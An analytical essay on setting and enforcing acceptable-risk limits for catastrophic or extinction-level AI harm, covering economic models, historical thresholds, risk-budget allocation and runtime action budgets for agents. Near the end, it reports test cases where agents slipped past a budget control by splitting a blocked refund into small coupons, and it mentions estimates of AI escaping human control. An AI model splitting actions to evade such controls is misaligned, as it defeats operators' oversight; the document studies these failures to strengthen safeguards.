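Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. They draw it as a *frequency–number curve*, which gives the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people. Dutch guidelines for sites that handle dangerous substances allow a chance of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Under these guidelines, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer, while British curves usually require it to be only ten times rarer.

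Koessler and colleagues report that under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter.

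| Unacceptable above | British curve | Dutch curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 deaths, over 30 years | 0.3% | 1 in 33 million |
| 8 billion deaths, per year | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |
| 8 billion deaths, over 30 years | 1 in 2.7 billion | 1 in 2 × 10^21 |

Nobody designed these curves for an event that kills 8 billion people, so the last two rows mostly reflect how steep each curve is. The figures for 1,000 deaths are more useful, but a regulator has to check what each one covers. The Dutch limit applies to one site. If a million AI deployments each met it, their total risk could be 1 in 1,000 a year, or 3 percent over 30 years.

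Heavy tails make the curves harder to meet. If AI death tolls had the tail index of 0.74 found in the cyber data, an event ten times as deadly would be only 5.5 times rarer. An AI risk that exactly met the British limit at 1,000 deaths would then be nearly twice the limit at 10,000 deaths and about 60 times the limit at 8 billion.

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that limits on AI risk eventually be stated as probability times severity per unit of time. A limit of one expected death a year, for example, would allow a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, or a 1-in-8-billion yearly chance of extinction. This has the same slope as the British curve, so it treats one enormous disaster as no worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

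Until severity is easier to measure, Campos and colleagues propose limiting the probability of a specific scenario. Purely as an illustration, they use a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over 30 years, that limit would allow a 96 percent chance of at least one such attack.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Limits copied from factories and tunnels leave out what AI might be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, builds a simple economic model that includes it. Each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a percentage g, but also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

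δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI produces 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk at today's incomes is therefore 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

Society should never start using AI if the risk is 2 percent a year, but if it is 1 percent, society should continue until v reaches 10. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33 percent total chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a maximum,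 however much people consume, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk, and it compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. When γ is 2, the future is then worth 325 years of today's consumption for each person now alive. With AI and 10 percent growth, it is worth about 342. The highest acceptable risk makes the two equal:

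1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%

| Highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than even infinite wealth. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they offset the years that extinction would take. Halving the death rate is a huge assumption, since it doubles the model's life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But by the same formula, even a fall in the death rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would double the acceptable risk at γ = 2, to about 9.7 percent.

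The result therefore depends mostly on two unknowns: the value of γ at incomes nobody has experienced, and how much longer AI would help people live. Jones says the model is meant to show which assumptions matter, not to settle the question. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject.

A risk can be acceptable as a whole and still be too high if reducing it is cheap. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, the figure American policymakers use. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the paper's scenarios, even without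 counting future generations. At the same value of life, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion to Americans alone.

### Ceilings close to zero

Physicists had a similar argument about a new particle collider, which had much smaller benefits. Before it started at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called that bound safe.

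In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound, a 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth in a ten-year run, by the world's population of 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that the bound alone was not reassuring enough, because no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. There were strong theoretical reasons to think the true risk may have been zero. The physicists had also said that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over 50 million ten-year runs, the bound was compatible with the Earth's probable destruction.

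Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people. Scaled to everyone on Earth, that becomes about 1 in 10^15 a year, and Kent thought the risk should be far lower. If the loss of future generations also counts, the limit tightens to 1 in 10^22, based on Kent's rough estimate of 10^17 lives over the next billion years.

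Kent concedes that weighing benefits might justify a looser limit. The benefits matter much more for AI than for a collider, because AI might prevent many deaths. The physicists also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable evidence about advanced AI.

A much looser threshold comes from the first atomic bomb test. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that the test would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this number. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

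The physicist Max Tegmark has revived the idea for AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The paper calls the original story apocryphal and gives its figure as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Kent's version. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant for their own systems. PC Gamer reports that his own estimate for highly advanced AI is 90 percent.

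Compton's threshold was for a single test, so applying it to a whole industry requires care. If developers made ten releases a year for 30 years, each with a separate risk of three in a million, the total risk would be about 0.09 percent, which is 300 times the threshold.

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell reasons that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. According to PC Gamer, Russell also gave the 1 in 100 million figure when he testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

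Russell's reasoning is loose. The American target for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times less strict than his starting point, and extinction is vastly more than 10 or 100 times worse than a meltdown. But his result is easier to defend. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year worldwide, which is few for a technology with large benefits. The stricter figure also roughly matches the "asteroid test" that Kent describes, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent is unconvinced by that test, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

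### How far apart the limits are

| Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, longer lives | 1 in 88 | 29% |
| Jones, γ = 2, growth only | 1 in 600 | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 3, growth only | 1 in 1,600 | 1.9% |
| Compton, Tegmark's version | 1 in a million | 1 in 33,000 |
| Compton, Kent's version | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| Russell, looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
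| Russell, stricter figure | 1 in a billion | 1 in 33 million |
| British curve, extended | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| Kent, people alive today | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 3 × 10^13 |
| Kent, with future people | 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 3 × 10^20 |

Forecasts of the actual risk differ by much less than this. Spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 comes to about 0.15 percent over 30 years, and the AI experts' 3 percent comes to about 1.2 percent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years, which would be at least 27 percent over 30 years if the danger stayed constant. (Many other quoted chances of "doom" are unusable here because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, they don't all refer to extinction.)

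Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 5,000 times Russell's looser limit. A government that adopted that limit could therefore act without deciding whose forecast was right. Under Jones's limits, however, the forecast matters a great deal. The researcher's 27 percent is far too high if AI brings only growth, but barely acceptable at γ = 2 if AI also doubles life expectancy.

### Consent and future people

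In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver asks first, but nobody has asked most of the world's population about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell likewise accuses the big technology companies of gambling with humanity's future.

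Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because one person could veto anything. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should set the limit, and Campos et al. say the process should be democratically legitimate. That is better than leaving it to developers, but a vote in one country can't give consent for people in other countries.

The risk a person should accept also depends on how much they consume. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. A strict global limit might therefore suit rich countries better than poor ones. However, the model assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate, and a poor person who expects little of the gain doesn't have the same reason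 to accept the risk.

Counting future people tightens the limit for Kent, but it can loosen the limit in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives make every later generation larger and the model counts the extra people as a benefit. Few of us would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction for that reason, which suggests that this way of adding up welfare leaves out something important.

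Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, offer a way to avoid much of this dispute. They argue that democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on the value of future generations, because the same reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do.

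### The cost of waiting

A strict limit could delay treatments that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve the death rate, a ten-year delay would mean roughly 300 million deaths that AI might have postponed. Defenders of a strict limit have to take those deaths into account.

But Jones's second model compares AI now with no AI ever, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose that waiting ten years would make AI completely safe. If γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate, then under the same equations waiting is better than starting now when the current risk is above about 6 percent. The threshold is 29 percent when the alternative is no AI ever. If AI brings only growth, the threshold falls from 4.9 to 1.6 percent. If the delay only halves the risk, the threshold is about 10 percent when AI also halves the death rate.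 Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and its corrected results include cases where some pause is best.

These thresholds are still far above Russell's limit. On this reasoning, someone who wants a limit of 1 in 100 million has to believe that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, that nobody may impose such a risk without consent, or that AI's benefits will be much smaller than Jones assumes. Delay is also worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing in the ten years, people would have gone without the benefits and still face the same risk.

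### Can a stated limit do harm?

Publishing a limit might make a terrible risk look respectable, because a company could tell the public that its chance of killing everyone was within the official limit, as if that settled the matter. But, as Stelling and colleagues argued, people can challenge a stated limit more easily than a hidden one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, should rest on the ordinary steps of risk management, which include setting an acceptable level of risk.

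Koessler and colleagues are more worried about the estimates than the limit. A fixed limit discourages a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also encourages the company to produce a low estimate. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step towards a disaster, so that no one can easily manipulate the total. For now, they would rely mainly on capability limits and use risk limits to help set them.

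This is sensible for an accident that kills 1,000 people, where an estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. At 1 in 100 million, today's tests and analyses aren't reliable enough to show that a powerful system complies. Russell's ceiling would therefore in effect ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction, until someone found a very strong argument that it couldn't. Its supporters may want that, but they should say so, because a ban has to be enforced differently from a risk budget that developers can use.

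A company within its limit might also stop trying to improve, or use up whatever room it has left. The British rule deals with this by requiring further safeguards even when risk is below the upper limit. Suppose the total risk of extinction from AI were 1 in 100 million a year. Halving it would save 40 expected lives a year, worth $400 million at the American value of $10 million per life. Under the British rule, developers would have to adopt a safeguard that halved the risk for $100 million a year, even though they were already within the limit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague and think it can discourage innovation, but without a rule like it, companies could easily treat the limit as a target.

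## How could a total limit be divided and enforced?

Suppose a regulator limits the chance that AI causes any event with more than 50 deaths to 1 percent over 30 years. Five developers each make four releases a year, or 600 over the whole period. By the union bound, the total stays within 1 percent if each release has at most a 1-in-60,000 chance of ever causing such an event. That share has to cover every use of the model, so if the model has a million deployments lasting one year each, each deployment can have a risk of only about 1 in 60 billion.

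If a sixth developer joins at the start and gets the same allowance for each release, the total rises to 1.2 percent. To keep it at 1 percent, the regulator has to cut the allowance for every release to 1 in 72,000. The cut is the same if the sixth developer joins after ten years, because the remaining two-thirds of the budget then has to cover 480 releases instead of 400. In both cases, the original five would have to make their models safer because a rival had joined.

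The regulator could avoid this by holding back a sixth of the budget for newcomers, but then the original five would have to meet the 1-in-72,000 limit from the start. Some of the reserve might also have to cover dangers that arise when different developers' models interact. *CENTRY*, the statistical method for tracking one system's risk, adds a separate term for interactions among the system's parts, and someone has to estimate its size.

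### Who gets how much?

Equal shares are simple, but developers can get around them by splitting. If shares are per developer, a company can double its share by becoming two companies, and if they are per release, it can gain shares by dividing one model into several. With a limit of 1 in 60,000 per release, a model with a 1-in-15,000 risk is at four times the limit, but four specialised versions with a 1-in-60,000 risk each would all pass.

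The regulator could instead give a larger share of the risk budget to models that do more good, such as one that finds new medicines. Developers would then exaggerate their models' benefits. Revenue is easier to check, but it measures what customers will pay, not how much good a model does, and allocating the budget in proportion to revenue would favour the companies that are already largest.

Tradable permits would let developers decide among themselves who takes the risk. The regulator could auction 600 permits, each for a 1-in-60,000 chance of catastrophe. Suppose one developer would have to spend $10 million to remove one permit's worth of risk, and another $200 million. If the first makes its model safer and sells its spare permit to the second for $50 million, the first gains $40 million, the second saves $150 million, and the total risk stays the same.

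A developer that understates its risk needs fewer permits, so the least honest or most overconfident company has the lowest costs. A rich company could also buy permits just to keep rivals out. Companies in carbon markets have a similar incentive to cheat, but an inspector can work out a factory's emissions from its fuel records. An inspector has no comparable way to measure whether an AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 60,000.

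Finance has a rule for losses that tend to happen together. Under *Euler allocation*, each participant's share depends on how much the total risk would rise if that participant did slightly more. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a framework for dividing risk among AI systems that carry out delegated tasks, gives the formula:

contribution of participant i = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the size of the participant's activity and R is the total risk. The contributions add up to R if doubling everyone's activity doubles R. Suppose three developers would each need a $100 million reserve on their own. Two of them use the same model and always fail together, while the third fails independently. Under the square-root formula that European insurers use, the three need $224 million in total. Euler allocation assigns $89 million to each of the two that share a model and $45 million to the third.

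Euler allocation gives developers a reason not to depend on the same model, but also a reason to exaggerate their differences, for instance by lightly retraining a shared model and calling it new. It doesn't help divide a probability limit based on the union bound, because the total is then a simple sum and each developer contributes only its own risk, whatever it shares with the others. It is better suited to deciding who pays into a compensation fund.

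### Spending the budget over time

Setting the share at 1 in 60,000 requires the regulator to forecast the number of releases over 30 years. If the five developers double their pace after ten years and the regulator doesn't adjust the share, the budget runs out in year 20 and nobody can release anything for the remaining decade. If the regulator adjusts the share as soon as the pace doubles, the share falls to 1 in 120,000.

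Researchers who run clinical trials have a similar problem. They usually accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a useless drug effective. If they check the data five times and apply the 5 percent standard each time, the chance of at least one false success rises to about 14 percent. Under a method called *alpha-spending*, they divide the 5 percent among the checks in advance. A common schedule allots very little to the early checks and most to the last, when the data are most informative. Once the researchers have made a check, they can't reuse the part allotted to it.

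An AI regulator could also use its risk budget slowly at first, while safety tests are poor. But it can only estimate how much of the budget a release has used, whereas trial statisticians know how much of theirs they have used because they choose the threshold for success themselves.

A developer who withdraws a model after several harmless years may want its share of the risk limit back. The Stanford Research Institute considered the same request in its 1975 study of the limit on contaminating other planets. NASA officials could think of the total as a pie, with each mission returning any part of its slice it hadn't used. Once a spacecraft had flown past Mars without hitting it, the chance that it had contaminated the planet was practically zero, so its whole slice seemed to be left over.

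The institute called this reasoning wrong. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette faces no further risk from that round, but a rule that restores the risk budget after each survival would let them keep playing indefinitely, and they would eventually die. The institute also considered 20 planetary flybys, each with a 6-in-100,000 chance of contaminating the planet. If each harmless flight restored the budget, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit all 20, even though their combined risk would be about 12 in 10,000.

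Refunding risk after good outcomes would also mean deducting extra after bad ones. If an early spacecraft had crashed into Mars by bad luck, the agency would have overspent its whole budget, even if the decision to launch had been sound. The institute thought planners should be accountable for the risk they accepted when they decided, whatever happened afterwards.

If a developer plans four releases but makes only three, however, another developer can safely have the fourth release's share, because that release has created no risk. A regulator can also take new evidence into account without giving refunds. It could deduct the risk of each release as estimated just before the release, never add anything back, and stop allowing releases when the deductions reach 1 percent. If several safe years made some kind of flaw look less likely, the regulator would deduct less for the next release. As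 long as the estimates are right on average, the chance of catastrophe as judged on the first day is at most 1 percent, whatever anyone learns later.

The institute's own rule was looser. In its example, a mission had two probes, and the second would fly only if the first failed to get results. Because the chance of that failure was 50 percent, planners could count only half of the second probe's risk in advance. This is mathematically correct, but it would tempt an AI developer to claim that it will probably never need its most dangerous release.

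### When a limit makes information look harmful

The Stanford Research Institute had a deeper objection to probability limits. It imagined a flyby worth $100 million with a 2-in-10,000 chance of hitting a planet. The planet has a 40 percent chance of having free water. A crash would be certain to contaminate the planet if it has water, and would have a 1 percent chance of doing so if it doesn't. The overall risk of contamination is about 8 in 100,000, which is within the mission's limit of 1 in 10,000, so the flight can go ahead.

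Now suppose the planners can find out about the water before the launch. If there is water, the risk is 2 in 10,000 and they have to cancel. This possibility lowers the mission's expected value from $100 million to $60 million, so its manager would pay up to $40 million to avoid finding out.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, its risk is 1 in 30,000, and otherwise the risk is practically zero. The average risk is 1 in 75,000, so the developer can release the model within its share of 1 in 60,000. Testing for the capability would give the developer a 40 percent chance of having to cancel the release and nothing to gain, since it can already release the model without the test.

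The institute's figures include only the mission's value, though, and leave out the harm that the information prevents. Finding out about the water cuts the average risk of contamination almost 70-fold, from about 8 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. The limit has worked well for everyone except the manager, who decides whether to investigate and loses by doing so. A regulator would therefore have to make the tests compulsory.

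The institute's alternative was to replace the limit with an explicit price on contamination. Planners would choose the plan with the highest value after subtracting that price times the chance of contamination. At a price of $750 billion, the flyby is worth $39 million if the planners don't know about the water and $59 million if they can find out first, so the information is now worth $20 million to the manager too.

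A price also doesn't depend on how many missions there will be. A sixth AI developer would face the same price as the other five, and nobody would have to recalculate their shares. But for the same reason, a price doesn't limit the total risk. If AI became valuable enough, every developer could pay and go ahead.

Someone also has to set the price, and the institute wanted an international body to do it. The body would first decide how far ahead to plan and put every outcome, including scientific discoveries, on one scale of value. The institute noted that existing decisions imply a price. If an agency spends $10 million to cut the chance of contamination from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it is acting as if contamination would cost $200 billion.

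For AI, the price depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. At the American value of $10 million per life, a 1-in-60,000 chance of killing 51 people would cost a developer $8,500. The same chance of killing all 8 billion people would cost $1.3 trillion, before counting any future generations. No developer could pay that, so for extinction the price would in practice ban any release with that much risk.

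As a compromise, the institute also suggested that agencies that have to keep a limit raise or lower the price until the best plan just meets the limit, then use that price for decisions within the plan. An auction of permits would produce a similar price. If a permit for a 1-in-60,000 risk sold for $50 million, developers would be acting as if a catastrophe cost $3 trillion.

### Budgeting each action of an agent

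The most developed AI design works at a much smaller scale. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and starts with a fixed budget. Before the agent does something with consequences, such as deleting data or paying a refund, the software estimates how much more that could cost than a safe alternative and adds a margin for error. If enough of the budget is left, the software sets that amount aside and lets the agent act. Otherwise it substitutes the safe alternative, such as noting a deletion in a log instead of carrying it out, or drafting a large payment for a person to approve.

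Chen uses alpha-spending to limit the chance that the reserves prove too small. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the allowed chance of a shortfall is 5 percent, each reserve may have at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of being too small. By the union bound, the chance of a shortfall anywhere in the series is then at most 5 percent. When an action turns out harmless, the software doesn't return the unused part of its reserve to the budget. Chen would use the outcome to set later prices instead.

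Chen tested the design on a database, on simulated customer refunds, and on existing records of GPT-4o handling requests in simulated retail and airline services. The budget needed to let through half of the agents' weighted authority (roughly, their power to do consequential things) ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for the database. On the database, agents could not carry out any destructive action with a budget of 6,250, but they carried out at least one in 53 percent of runs with a budget of 6,500. The average loss rose from $227 to $947, close to the roughly $1,075 lost with no controls. A small error in setting the budget could therefore remove most of the protection.

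In a live trial with three models, the software prevented every loss in all 30 runs with a budget of 500. Deleting the table in question required a reserve of about 6,400, so the budget could never cover it. The trial therefore shows that the software can block actions that exceed the budget, but not that the reserves are the right size. Chen had not yet checked on new data whether the reserves were large enough as often as the guarantee requires.

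The most useful result for a regulator is a failed test in which the software blocked a $500 refund but let an agent issue ten $50 coupons. The refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500, while each coupon was small enough to need no reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up all the payments to the same customer and pricing them together before allowing any. A related paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), proves that splitting an activity can't lower the charge within one account. The proof doesn't cover an operator who spreads the same activity over several sessions, companies or intermediary agents.

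*CENTRY* limits the chance that one system's data, hardware or model will exceed its own share of the risk budget at any step in a stated period. If the limit is 5 percent over 100 steps, an equal split allows each of the three parts a 1 in 6,000 chance at each step. The developer must subtract the possible error in its probability estimates from this allowance. If the error could be larger than 1 in 6,000, nothing is left and the guarantee no longer applies.

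The paper illustrates the method with a medical assistant that answers a question about two drugs too confidently. The method traces the overconfidence to a poor data source, requires two approved sources to agree, and predicts that the risk rating will fall from 0.98 to 0.02. But these numbers were chosen for the example, and the paper says the example isn't evidence that the method works.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting* is less specific. It proposes combining Euler allocation with engineering targets for each component and payments that reward honest reporting, but as design principles rather than a tested system. It describes verification as the weakest link for AI. It also recommends large safety margins, citing the factors of 100 to 1,000 that drug regulators use. With a factor of 100, a developer allotted a risk of 1 in 60,000 would need an estimated risk of no more than 1 in 6 million.

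These designs are most convincing for frequent, repairable losses, such as mistaken refunds, where an operator can compare the reserves with the actual losses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the operator would need a price or probability from another source.

### Keeping the ledger honest

Under an industry-wide budget, somebody has to record how much risk each developer has used. Developers shouldn't keep this record themselves, because each would gain by underreporting. A regulator could keep it and have independent assessors estimate the risk. Each developer would reserve its share before a release, as Chen's software reserves money before an action, so that two developers couldn't both claim the last of the budget.

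The regulator needs triggers for a halt that take effect before a catastrophe. One would be running out of budget, which would stop new releases. Another would be a serious near miss or test result that raises the estimated risk of a model already in use. Like European insurance supervisors, the regulator could have an early threshold that requires a recovery plan and a later one that requires a halt. It should decide beforehand what a halt means. If a hospital's AI system stops without warning, patients may die, so the hospital needs a fallback it has already tested.

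Chen requires the safe alternative to be fixed before anyone knows the price of an action, because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick whichever alternative made the price look lowest. A regulator that measures marginal risk should fix its baseline for the same reason. Otherwise, the total risk can rise with each release.

Inspectors can't tell from a lack of catastrophes whether a developer is under-reporting its risk. Suppose a developer reports a 1-in-60,000 risk of catastrophe for each release when the true risk is 1 in 6,000. After 120 releases over 30 years, there is a 98 percent chance that none has caused a catastrophe. Inspectors would therefore have to check the evidence behind the estimate by repeating the developer's tests, reading its incident logs and interviewing its staff. Fines also have to account for the chance that under-reporting goes undetected. If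 under-reporting saves $20 million and audits detect it 10 percent of the time, the fine must exceed $200 million for under-reporting to lose money on average.

In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studies how an operator might cheat an insurer, and some of the remedies would also work for a regulator.

| How an operator could cheat | Chen's remedy |
|---|---|
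| Spread one activity over related companies or accounts | Charge for the total of everything under common control |
| Insure a reliable model, then run a less reliable one | Set penalties so that naming the wrong model never pays |
| Use a model whose faulty commands never reach the price check | Charge a fee for each faulty command instead of counting it as safe |

In Chen's tests, about 36 percent of the commands from one model, Kimi-K2.5, were so badly formed that the software couldn't price them. If the insurer had counted them as harmless, it would have rewarded the least reliable model. Similarly, a regulator shouldn't assume that a month without an incident report had no incidents.

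Chen proves that these remedies work under stated conditions, but some of those conditions are hard to meet. The rule against related companies, for example, assumes that the insurer can identify all of them. Payments that reward honest reports can only reveal what a developer believes, so a developer who wrongly believes its model is safe will still report a low risk. Chen also warns that a contract nobody can cheat may still cover an unsafe system.

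### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, the developer can't recall the copies people download. The regulator can still fine the developer, but it can't stop the risk from those copies.

The ledger should therefore deduct the whole future risk of a published model on the day of release. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the developer hosts it for two years and then withdraws it, the total risk is 1 in 500,000. If people keep using copies for 30 years, it is about 1 in 33,000, which is nearly twice the share for one release.

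The real difference could be larger or smaller. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards or connect it to tools that didn't exist when its developer tested it. But most people will probably stop using an old model once better ones are available, and defences against it may improve. If the estimate turns out too low, the regulator can compensate only by cutting the shares of future releases. Stolen weights create the same problem, so the risk of theft should count against a hosted model's share too.

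### Company, national and international limits

| Who sets the limit | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company | It knows its own systems best and can stop them fastest | It can loosen the limit, and it can't control its rivals |
| A country | It can inspect developers, fine them and block releases | It can't inspect developers abroad |
| An international body | Its limit can cover the total | It needs governments to let outsiders inspect their developers |

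A company could start alone by adopting a fifth of the 1 percent budget, which would give each of its 120 releases the same 1-in-60,000 share as before. This would limit its own contribution and show others how the accounting works, but it wouldn't limit the total risk. A company losing customers to less careful rivals would also have a strong reason to raise its limit.

A national limit is easier to enforce but covers only the developers in that country. Suppose three of the five developers are in a country that holds them to their combined share of 0.6 percent, while the two abroad take ten times their allowed risk, or 4 percent together. The total could then be as high as 4.6 percent. Halving the limit for the country's own developers would reduce the total only to 4.3 percent, while persuading the other two to comply would reduce it to 1 percent.

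A country could require foreign developers to accept inspections before they sell to its citizens, and could count their models against its own risk budget. This would influence a developer that wanted the country's customers, but not a military laboratory or someone who gives a model away.

An international body could set the total limit and give each country a share, as COSPAR did for missions to Mars. Governments would probably argue over the shares much as companies would. A country with many developers would want to divide the budget in proportion to current releases, while one hoping to catch up would prefer equal shares or a large reserve for newcomers. Inspectors would also need access to models that governments consider military secrets.
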